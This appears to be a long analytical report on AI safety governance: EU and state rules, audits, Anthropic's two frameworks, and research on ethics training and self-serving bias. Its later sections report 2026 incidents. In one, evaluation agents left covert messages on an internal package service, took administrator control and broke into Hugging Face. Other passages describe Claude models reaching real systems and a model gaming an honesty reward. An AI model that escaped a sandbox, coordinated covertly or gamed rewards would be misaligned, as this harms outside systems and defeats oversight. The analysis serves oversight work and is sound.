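The European Union has come closer to writing the minimum standard itself. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide METR published for staff at AI developers, the AI Act sets general duties for companies whose most powerful models are on sale in Europe, and the EU's Code of Practice describes steps that satisfy them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more requests for information. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and the guide says the European Commission begins enforcement in August 2026.

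The Code sets rules on some matters that American law leaves to each company. A developer must bring in qualified independent evaluators for a new model unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Evaluators need adequate access, staff and computing power. They also need time, since in a weekend they could do little more than confirm that the model runs, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days with it before release.

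The Code's security rules show what changes when an outsider writes the rules. The Code lets each developer choose the attackers it will defend against, but the list must at least include outside attackers who don't work for a government, and insiders. Anthropic amended its own security standard to leave out sophisticated insiders, but it can't simply amend the Code to do the same. It could still argue that the Code's "insider threats" means only less sophisticated ones, but it would have to persuade the Commission.

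Much of the Code nonetheless depends on words like "adequate" and "appropriate", and the company is the first to judge what they require. Whether the Code works better than an in-house framework will depend on how often the Commission disagrees with the company's judgment.

### Who audits, and what they examine

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, along with any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the premises and take no notes.

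The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, explain any material deviations, and describe the methods and evidence behind the findings. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for carrying out the framework have real authority. At Anthropic, an auditor could ask whether the Responsible Scaling Officer had ever delayed a release and what happened afterwards. The answers could reveal more than a check on whether the company published its documents on time.

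Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions and may remove material to protect trade secrets and security, among other things, so officials may not see the passage they most need.

The developer also chooses its auditor. An audit firm with five large developers as clients would lose about a fifth of its fees if one left, so it would be under pressure to keep them satisfied even if no payment depended on a particular finding. Legislators could reduce this pressure by having a public body assign auditors, or by making developers change them every few years.

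About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its own procedures that is close to a simple compliance check. The reviewer can tell whether the company published its Risk Reports on time, gave the full versions to enough employees, and updated the board each quarter on reports of noncompliance. Anthropic would pass if it followed every step, even if it had badly underestimated a danger.

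Reviews of Risk Reports are less common, but they do examine the reasoning. Anthropic's conditions for choosing these reviewers are in some ways stricter than Illinois' conditions for auditors. Reviewers must not have relatives or partners at Anthropic, and should not come from organisations that depend entirely on AI companies for their income. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether its redactions were reasonable, and lets them publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information. It calls the process an experiment because no well-established organisations do this work, though Illinois will need such organisations by January 2028.

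Companies can also get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside certifier checks whether the company has an AI policy, gives people clear responsibilities, assesses its risks, keeps its staff competent and reviews its own performance. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. The standard doesn't set a level of danger at which a company must hold back a model, and the certifier doesn't test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A certificate is reasonable evidence that a company has an orderly system for making decisions, but the company can still make bad ones. For example, it might set its danger thresholds far too high.

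### Legal duties to teach

Lawmakers have taken much less interest in whether staff understand the codes. The framework duties in California, New York and Illinois don't mention training. A framework has to describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out. A company could list its training courses there, and would then have to give them. California does require developers to tell their risk staff about the legal protection for people who report dangers. A developer therefore has to teach these employees how to report a breach of the framework, but not what the framework requires.

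The EU did make teaching a duty. Article 4 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply or use AI systems to do what they can to make sure that staff who work with them have sufficient "AI literacy". Companies must consider what the staff already know and where they will use the systems. This is a standard rather than a rule, since the article doesn't specify a course, a number of hours or a test. It also concerns AI in general, so an engineer could understand well how a model works and what harm it can do without knowing when her employer's code requires her to stop a release.

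Outside auditors could fill some of the gap without a new law. An Illinois auditor assessing a developer's internal controls could test a sample of employees on unfamiliar cases.

### Anthropic's two documents

If the state can fine a company for breaking its own promises, the company has a reason to promise less. For example, one developer facing the Illinois audit might promise to repeat its safety tests every 90 days, then finish a round three weeks late. Another might promise to test "at appropriate intervals" and test once a year. The auditor may have to report a deviation at the first company, even though it tests about four times as often, and can give the second a clean report.

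Anthropic's response to SB 53 tests this objection. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it cited its RSP as an example of the practices the law would formalise. But on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of making the RSP the binding document. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) noted that Anthropic was the first major developer to set out its plans for complying with the law.

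Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner than the RSP. She writes that it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The state can enforce this vague document but can't directly enforce the RSP, which contains the detailed promises. She takes this as a sign that even the most safety-conscious developer responds to a binding law by minimising its commitments, and she expects the others to follow.

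Anthropic said in its post on the compliance framework that the framework would address SB 53 and other legal requirements. The RSP would remain a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law or goes beyond it. According to the RSP, Anthropic wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than expand it to cover every legal duty.

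The two documents do cover different risks. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The RSP covers graver harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, none of which has its own threshold in the current RSP. The RSP has a threshold for automated AI research, which SB 53 doesn't list as a danger.

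These differences justify having two documents, but they don't explain why Anthropic should promise less in the legal one where the subjects overlap. Both cover biological weapons. In the current RSP, Anthropic says it will keep its filters and access controls at least as strong as the ones it introduced in 2025. It could have put the same promise in the compliance framework. That promise would still let engineers replace a safeguard when they find a better one, and SB 53 lets a company amend its framework at any time.

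When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the separation between the RSP and its legal framework made less difference than Gallagher's account suggests. If the RSP had been that framework, SB 53 would only have required Anthropic to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and it published both anyway. Anthropic had written in December that the law would stop companies from abandoning such commitments "quietly", but the law would not have stopped them from doing so openly.

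Anthropic's choice to name a document other than the RSP as its legal framework matters more if it leaves a promise in the RSP and then breaks it. If it let its filters for biological weapons weaken, or published a Risk Report two months late, that choice would make it hard for the attorney general to sue for a breach of the RSP. In February, by contrast, the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a table that named particular safeguards.

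SB 53 still applies to some of what Anthropic says about the RSP, though, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic claimed to be following the RSP when it knew it wasn't, the state could seek a penalty. An honest mistake would not be penalized if the statement was reasonable. The attorney general might also argue that the RSP is a "frontier AI framework", because the law defines one simply as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic would reply that it has published a different framework for that purpose.

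The objection is partly right. Anthropic has kept its detailed code and revised it five times since SB 53 took effect, but it put less into the document that the state can enforce. We can't tell from one company's choice how the rest will behave, and Anthropic had an unusually detailed policy to protect. But they all have the same incentive to put less into the enforceable document, and an audit doesn't remove it. As Gallagher points out, an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed the compliance framework would probably find that it had.

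An enforceable minimum written by someone other than the developers would weaken their incentive to write vague frameworks. Suppose a regulator required every large developer to test before release whether its models can help with biological weapons, and to report the results in a common form. A developer could no longer avoid that duty by writing a vague framework, though it could still promise more in a voluntary document. New York's Department of Financial Services may be able to write such a minimum from January 2027. It would have to find people who understand the tests, and many of them work for the companies it would be regulating.

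## Whether teaching a code changes what staff do

A company that relies on its own code needs its courses to change how engineers build and test models, and a licensing board needs its exam to do the same. A completion rate like Microsoft's 99% doesn't show whether this happens.

Good evidence is scarce. Zachary Kowaleski, an accounting researcher at the University of Notre Dame, attributes this to the difficulty of observing both people's training and their later behaviour, according to Insurance Journal's *Teaching Ethics* (2019). Many researchers instead ask people what they would do.

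### Reading a code before a decision

The experiment that Mittelstadt cited in his criticism of AI principles tested a very light form of teaching, a single reading of a code. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was ACM's code, showed them a short version, and linked to the full text.

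Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most of which came from questions programmers posted online. One was about downloading an employer's data to a personal hard drive to work from home. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software detected an emissions test and made the car run more cleanly until the test was over. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

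Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma. The researchers tracked whether students opened the full code, but didn't track professionals, partly for privacy reasons. The result was the same when they excluded two students who hadn't opened the code and had spent less than 30 seconds on the background page.

The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have written the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't (43% against 38%). Chance could easily produce a gap that size. A striking number of people chose to cheat a safety test a few minutes after reading a code that puts the public good first.

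The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. On a dilemma that split the professionals evenly, the two groups would have had to differ by about 19 percentage points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and by more once the researchers corrected for testing 11 dilemmas. If the code had changed the minds of 10 people in every 100, the researchers would probably have missed it. The comparison group had also been told that their imaginary employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with nothing.

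The choice of dilemmas may also have made it harder to detect an effect of the code. The researchers preferred cases on which their pilot participants disagreed, reasoning that nobody needs a code for an easy one, but broad principles may help least in disputed cases. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

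A side result was more encouraging. When asked whether they recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest that developers may learn more from seeing how their own decisions resemble a famous case. But students who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with.

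### Studying for an exam

A change to the qualification exam for investment advisers in the United States made it possible to test whether more teaching on rules and ethics affects real conduct. In 2010 the exam began to cover less of both and more technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who had passed the two versions. They matched people who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, so neither a strict firm nor a badly run branch could explain the difference. Those who had passed the version with more ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. According to Insurance Journal, the study covered nearly 1.2 million advisers and other financial representatives.

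A reduction of a quarter is large in relative terms, but misconduct may be rare. If 40 in every 10,000 advisers would otherwise commit misconduct in a given year, the fuller ethics section would bring that down to 30, or one fewer case per 1,000 advisers. That reduction could easily justify the extra study, since one dishonest adviser can ruin several families. But a firm with 500 advisers would have only one fewer case every two years, too small a change to notice in its own records.

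The study did not randomise the advisers, and the two groups entered the business at different times. People who qualified before 2010 had more experience in any given year, and some had started work before the financial crisis. Comparing colleagues within a branch doesn't remove those differences. The study could also count only misconduct that came to light. Even so, this is much better evidence than a survey of intentions, because it measures actual conduct that could cost clients money.

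Kowaleski and colleagues think the exam changed advisers' idea of acceptable conduct, beyond teaching them particular rules or influencing who chose to qualify. Sutherland told MIT Sloan that ethics training can make people value their reputation more and feel worse about misconduct.

The advisers who had studied more ethics were also more likely to leave an employer during a scandal, and Kowaleski and colleagues found that such departures predicted further scandals. If a course had the same effects at an AI developer, it would make some engineers less willing to take part in misconduct, but the company could lose the people most likely to object to it.

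### Why the exam may have done more

The two results are compatible. An experiment with 105 professionals could easily miss an effect that shows up among a million advisers. The teaching was also very different. Candidates for a professional exam study for weeks, have to recall the material under pressure, and can't practise if they fail. They usually do this early, before picking up habits from colleagues. McNamara's participants read a page for a researcher they would never meet and faced no consequences for ignoring it.

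Both groups of advisers had to pass an exam, and both exams covered some ethics. The study is therefore about how much an exam emphasises ethics, and doesn't show what would happen if an occupation introduced an exam. It still gives some support to licensing AI engineers, since a change of syllabus seems to have made a difference years later. A company could copy part of the arrangement by requiring engineers to pass a demanding test before running high-risk evaluations, but it would have to resist making the test easier whenever a project was short of people. The advisers' employers couldn't make their exam easier, because an association of state securities regulators designs it and a separate body administers it.

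The result is less certain to carry over to the disputes described earlier. Nearly everyone in the business recognises that an adviser shouldn't trade without a client's permission, but an engineer who decides that a gain of 12 points isn't "material" may sincerely believe it. Training that makes people more reluctant to break a clear rule could leave them as divided as before about an unclear one. McNamara's dilemmas were closer to the engineer's case, and the code had no detectable effect there.

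### What pooled studies of ethics courses add

Researchers have pooled the results of many ethics courses and reached different conclusions about how well they work. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* pooled 25 programmes and found a minimal effect on people's perceptions, awareness and behaviour. A later review, *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017), found that focused workshops for people already in work were especially effective. In the sciences, researchers who pooled 66 studies of 106 courses, with about 10,000 participants, found sizable benefits and thought the teaching had improved considerably over the previous decade.

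Researchers combine such different studies by converting each result into an effect size, usually the change in the average score divided by the spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points around the average and a course raises the average by 5, the effect size is 0.5. The calculation is the same whether the score comes from a quiz on the rules, a questionnaire about attitudes or a record of what people did at work. A course that teaches the answers to its own quiz can therefore have a large effect size without changing anyone's conduct.

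This weakness is common. The 2017 review of business courses found considerable problems with many of the outcome measures. Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues note in *How Do We Know What Works?* that ethics training has a positive effect on average but that its effectiveness varies considerably between programmes. Because of this variation, the average is of little use to a company deciding whether to keep its own course.

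Medicine has taught ethics for far longer than AI companies have, but its studies of that teaching are not much stronger. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* reviewed 26 of them. Eleven had a comparison group that received no teaching, five described random assignment, and eight checked on people months or years later. Only one tested people before and after the course, compared them with an untaught group, and followed up later.

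The format of a course seems to matter. In the pooled science courses, online teaching worked best when it kept to compliance rules, while discussion of how to reason through a problem worked best face to face. Courses that mixed the two did best overall. Microsoft's threat-modelling workshops and Google's two-day "Moral Imagination" workshop are closer to these successful formats than an annual course for everyone, which is a reason to expect more from them. Even so, an engineer could enjoy the discussion and still launch the same product.

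Teaching can also backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* tested a technique meant to make scientists less willing to use such practices. The results did not support the main hypothesis, and the technique seemed to encourage people to rationalise what they did. The article also cites research in which ethics training left people overconfident about their ability to handle problems. A course on the safety framework might likewise give an AI engineer better arguments for a lenient reading she already preferred.

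The same article suggests that reforming researchers' workplaces may achieve more than trying to reform the researchers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic took much the same approach after their models attacked other organisations' systems in 2026.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the attack

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents ran in sandboxes, but they could download software packages from an internal service called Artifactory, and many shared the same login. In May some began leaving notes for one another there. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed an agent using Artifactory as a message board in late May, more than six weeks before the attack, and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

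On June 27 a monitoring tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network for openings. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control. They took the service offline and removed the shared login. But the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though other staff had seen it twice. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The agents built a new message board the next day, and by July 11 they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

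Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Missing a sign is a different failure from not acting on it. The responders on June 27 investigated the sign and worked out much of what was happening, so they didn't miss it. They may have thought it unremarkable, because an agent that is supposed to hack something will naturally set off hacking alarms. Practice on realistic cases might have helped them avoid this error of judgment. The team that saw the message board in May may have had a different problem, such as not knowing whom to tell.

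OpenAI's remedy is mostly procedural. The company is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. Automated alerts now page researchers and security engineers. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The new rule changes what a responder should do when she doubts an alert. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the alert is real. If she needed a good reason to stop a run, she would probably let it continue, but the new rule requires her to pause it. The rule might have stopped the evaluation on June 27, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. That depends on whether OpenAI would have counted a scan of its own network as one of the most severe alerts, and on whether a responder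 could have called an alert "false" because the behaviour, though real, looked harmless. Someone has to teach responders what "most severe" and "false" mean.

### Misconfigured tests and dismissed warnings at Anthropic

In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed on July 30, Claude models reached real computer systems because someone had left internet access open in an outside partner's test environment. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, and in one case a fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. For most evaluations, it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

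The first of these incidents occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the company started reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office found nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Anthropic screens the tasks it trains its models on, because a model that can cheat on one task may learn to cheat more widely. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, and flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers had to apply a standard to doubtful cases, and Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

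According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. A course might have prompted somebody to ask whether the classifiers were on, but a routine automatic check could have detected the problem on the first day.

Anthropic's changes rely heavily on checks of that kind. Outside partners that test its unreleased models with weaker cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices, including verifying the settings before every evaluation and telling the model that certain actions are forbidden, rather than that they are impossible. A program blocks attempts to escape the test environment and alerts a person. Anthropic is also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. In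 a follow-up assessment, Anthropic described further tests for its models and more work on how it trains them.

In their August posts, both companies set out to explain what would prevent a repeat of the incidents. The posts discuss training models at length but don't mention training staff. Both companies may have trained their staff before the incidents, or retrained them since, without thinking it worth announcing.

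Automated checks seem a better remedy than teaching for misconfigured tests. An engineer can know that a sandbox shouldn't have internet access and still leave it open when tired, whereas a program can check every sandbox. The case for automated checks is weaker for the on-call advice and the dismissed flags, where people had the information and misjudged it. Staff judgment also sometimes worked well. In February, Anthropic's staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty, so they discarded three days of training and fixed the tasks. It is unclear whether teaching makes such decisions more common.

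### A trial inside a developer

A developer could test whether teaching a code changes what staff do by running a randomised trial among the teams that configure evaluations, review flagged training tasks and answer alerts. It should randomise whole teams, because an engineer who learned something useful would tell teammates. All the teams would take the usual course and follow the same escalation rules, but only some would get extra teaching, so the trial would measure what that teaching adds to good procedure.

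Half the teams, chosen by lottery, would spend a few hours each month working through unfamiliar cases, some based on the company's own incidents. The rest would get the same sessions after six months. Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues (2013), in *Building research capacity in Botswana*, used a similar approach to test research ethics training. All their participants attended two two-day seminars, and the researchers randomised only the accompanying online teaching, so nobody went without training.

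To measure behaviour, a company could plant problems and record how often staff report them, within a set time, to someone who can stop the run. It could leave a test model with access to a sealed imitation of the internet, send a realistic alert in the middle of the night, or add a flawed task to those the monitors had flagged. Some of the problems should arrive shortly before a launch, when reporting them is most unwelcome.

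The company would also need to plant harmless decoys. If trained teams reported 80% of the planted problems but only 10% of the decoys, the course would have taught them to tell the difference. If they instead reported 70% of the decoys, they would mostly have learned to report everything, and responders would soon start ignoring their reports.

Planting problems also keeps the trial to a manageable size. If the trial counted real misconduct instead, at the invented rate of 40 cases per 10,000 people a year, it would need about 55,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of a quarter. No AI developer has so many engineers. Suppose instead that untrained staff report 40% of planted problems and the company wants to detect a rise to 60%. It would need about 95 planted problems per group if the results were independent. Members of a team tend to react alike, so a safer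 figure is about 135 per group, or 27 teams with five problems each. Only a large developer could find 54 suitable teams for the two groups, though several smaller ones could run the trial together.

Staff should know in advance that such tests will happen, but not when. The people who score the responses shouldn't know which teams had the extra sessions. An outside group should hold the list of planted problems and publish the results even if the sessions made no difference, because a company that has paid for a course has some interest in finding that it works.

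## Why people read rules in their own favour, and what prevents it

People can read a rule in their own favour without meaning to cheat. In 1979 the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis told people that one worker had spent 7 hours on a task and received $25, and asked what a second worker should get for spending 10 hours on it. On average, people cast as the second worker thought $35.24 was fair, while people cast as the first thought $30.29 was. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes the gap of nearly $5 as evidence of a self-serving bias.

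Both answers have some basis. The second worker would get $35.71 at the same hourly rate, or $25 if both workers got the same total. The people who had supposedly worked longer gave answers close to $35.71, and the others gave answers about halfway between the two amounts. A word like "fair" or "material" often allows more than one honest principle, and people seem to lean toward the one that suits them.

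### The same lawsuit from two sides

The best-known experiments on this bias use a real lawsuit from Texas. A motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision that no witness saw. The driver had been drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicted on whether he was impaired. The researchers picked an ambiguous case because they thought it was more likely to produce self-serving judgments than a simple one.

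In the first version, from 1993, researchers randomly assigned 80 undergraduates and 80 law students to a side, then gave them all the same case file. The participants predicted what a judge would award and said what settlement would be fair. According to Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, the plaintiffs' predictions were $14,527 higher than the defendants' on average, and their fair settlements were $17,709 higher. The difference in predictions was almost half the judge's award of $30,560.

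Pairs who disagreed more about the award were less likely to settle. Bias may prevent settlement, or stubborn people may both make biased predictions and bargain badly. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, separated the two explanations by varying when people learned which side they were on. One group learned it before reading the file. The other read the file, predicted the award and named a fair settlement, and learned their side only just before negotiating.

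According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), the negotiator playing the defendant started with $10, and each dollar stood for $10,000 in the lawsuit. Each pair had six five-minute rounds to reach a deal. Every round that ended without one cost both sides $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if all six failed, the judge's award applied.

People who learned their side late showed no self-serving bias and settled more successfully. The lack of bias isn't surprising, since they made their predictions before they had a side to favour. Their success in settling is more informative, because they had a side when they negotiated and half an hour to argue for it, yet their earlier view of the case still helped them agree. Autor suggests in his lecture notes that this is because people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they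 have already made.

Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes another part of the experiment that supports this explanation. After negotiating, everyone rated how much weight a judge would give to 16 arguments, eight for each side. Although everyone had seen the same pages, the two sides' ratings differed more when people had known their side while reading.

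Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers, and people again settled less often if they had known their side while reading. The effect was substantially smaller than in the original, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that found a similar bias outside the laboratory. The researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other school districts made a suitable comparison, and the choices were self-serving. This evidence is weaker than the laboratory evidence because the negotiators may have answered strategically and were not randomly assigned to their sides. But a team at an AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides whether a gain in performance is "material", because it must also decide which earlier model to compare the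 new one with.

### Paying people to be accurate

If people knew how far their role had swayed them, they could correct for it when they had a reason to. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can do this. They asked 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms to judge five invented cases in which accounting standards gave no clear answer. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. The researchers told half of the auditors that the company in each case had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outsider thinking of investing in it.

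The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, but it appeared even though nobody was really paying these auditors for an opinion or expecting them to defend it. They also had reasons to be careful. The consent form mentioned bias in its title, and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. On a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, the two groups differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

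For a second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people who were not auditors. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller, each with an agent, negotiated the sale of a company. The agents first advised their clients openly on the price. Each agent then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's true value, and received an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million.

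In private, the sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both groups knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. The sellers' agents thought it had raised their figure by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. These estimates add up to about $1 million, roughly an eighth of the actual $7.8 million gap between their valuations.

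Part of the gap may have come from the clients' figures. The agents had seen a partisan valuation before making their own, and people's estimates tend to move toward a number they have already seen. But the agents' role still affected their valuations after the researchers adjusted for the clients' figures.

Three dollars is a weak incentive to be careful, but larger rewards haven't worked well either. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which students playing prosecutors or defence lawyers could earn 100 euros by accurately predicting a court's ruling, and the reward did not reduce their bias.

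In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) propose moral seduction theory to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. This affects how much weight to give insiders' assurances. Karnofsky didn't think the pressure to find Anthropic's models below its thresholds had led to any unreasonable calls. He may be right, but the agents in the experiment also believed, wrongly, that they had mostly resisted the pressure of their role.

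### Shares in the company

Employees who own shares in a developer have a financial interest in how it interprets its safety rules. Suppose an engineer holds $3 million in shares and must decide whether a clause requires another month of tests. She thinks the delay would reduce the company's value by 1%, which would cost her $30,000. Skipping the tests would add a 0.5% chance of a disaster that made her shares worthless, an expected loss of $15,000. Her shares therefore give her a reason to read the clause narrowly, even though a disaster would wipe them out, because her expected loss doesn't include the harm to everyone else.

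Moore and colleagues varied such incentives in their second experiment and found no significant difference in agents' private valuations. Some agents received a flat $9, others earned 50 cents for every $1 million by which the price moved in their client's favour, and a third group could receive up to $10 in future business if the client chose to give it to them.

This shouldn't reassure a company whose staff hold a lot of shares. The 56 agents were split among six combinations of role and payment, so the researchers could have missed a fairly large effect. A price change of $5 million was also worth only $2.50 to an agent on commission, while an engineer's shares might be worth more than her house.

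In a third experiment, Moore and colleagues paid every agent a flat fee, so the agents had nothing to gain from favouring their clients. The sellers' agents still valued the company $5.2 million higher than the buyers' agents did. A developer could remove one source of bias by forbidding its safety reviewers to own shares, or by paying them in cash, but the reviewers would still feel loyalty to the colleagues waiting for an answer.

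This loyalty may be harder to notice than the money. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who are paid to take a partisan position can tell themselves they did it for the money, while people who take it out of loyalty lack that explanation and may come to believe the position instead. If so, a form on which reviewers declare their shareholdings would miss this source of bias.

The third experiment also tested whether distance from the client helps. Some agents spent a few minutes getting to know their clients, some only exchanged papers with them, and some never met them. Those who never met their clients leaned $1.4 million toward the client's interest, compared with $3.5 million for the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, but a company could test the idea cheaply.

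### Experience and professional training

The evidence on lawyers gives little support to the hope that licensed professionals learn to set their clients' interests aside. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of how often one side in 2,000 California civil trials rejected a settlement offer and then did worse in court. Plaintiffs did so in 61% of cases and defendants in 24%, though the defendants' errors were far more expensive, averaging $1.14 million. Neither a lawyer's years of experience nor the ranking of the lawyer's law school affected the error rate.

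The study covers only disputes that reached trial, so it can't show how often lawyers in general misjudge a case. Most cases settle, perhaps often because the lawyers judged them well. But if experience protected lawyers from this mistake, the more experienced lawyers in the sample would probably have made it less often.

Experience helps only if people find out that they were wrong and then blame their own judgment. Babcock and colleagues doubt that this happens often in litigation. A lawyer might need many disappointing verdicts before concluding that she was at fault, not the judges. Staff who interpret a safety framework get even less correction, because a lenient reading usually has no visible consequence. A model released without a test may do no harm, whether or not the code required the test.

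Training may work better against political bias than against this sort of partisanship. Judges have no client and are expected to keep their politics out of their rulings, so their role and their training both encourage impartiality. A lawyer's role is to take the client's side, and a product manager's is to get the product out, so training them to be impartial goes against what their jobs reward. Evidence that trained people can read a law without favouring their political party would therefore not show that they can read a company's code impartially when they want to launch a product.

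Professionals can also be biased about the rules that govern them. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Loewenstein and others found signs of bias when physicians and financial planners judged policies meant to regulate their own professions. The researchers became interested after hearing objections to a hospital's new conflict-of-interest policy and wondering whether the same objections would seem ridiculous if disguised as being about another field. Loewenstein still thinks professionals should help draft such policies, and they do know things about the work that outsiders don't. But a licensing board run mainly by AI engineers might share some of the bias it was meant to correct.

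### Warning people and making them list weaknesses

In earlier work with the Texas lawsuit, Babcock and her colleagues found that warning people about the bias affected neither its size nor the number of settlements. One researcher whom Stark and Milyavsky cite called such warnings "absolutely worthless". The people Babcock's team warned expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

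In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock and colleagues paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant and made their results count toward their grades. Before predicting the award, half of the students read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs.

| | No list | List of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
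| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine of the 26 pairs without a list failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs with a list. The students who made lists still differed about the award, but the plaintiff's prediction was no longer systematically higher than the defendant's. The exercise takes a few minutes and appears to have removed most of the bias, which warnings had not reduced.

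But the instructions may have helped in other ways. They told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants that judges often award more than defendants expect, which is a fairly direct hint about how to change a prediction. Stark and Milyavsky also print a longer version, which says that plaintiffs' and defendants' estimates typically differ by $20,000. If the students read that version, the experiment tested a warning and a list together. The list was probably still necessary, since warnings alone had failed.

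Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 students from 12 American law schools, this time casting them as the two sides' lawyers. Making a list again reduced the bias in their predictions of the award, but it did not remove the bias in their views of a fair settlement. Stark and Milyavsky had also changed the question about fairness, asking what the students themselves considered fair instead of what a neutral third party would.

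A list of weaknesses gives a person a reason to revise a prediction, because the prediction can turn out to be wrong. But she can keep her own idea of fairness by deciding that the weaknesses don't matter much. Many disputed clauses in staff codes require a judgment more like the one about fairness, such as whether a safeguard is "adequate".

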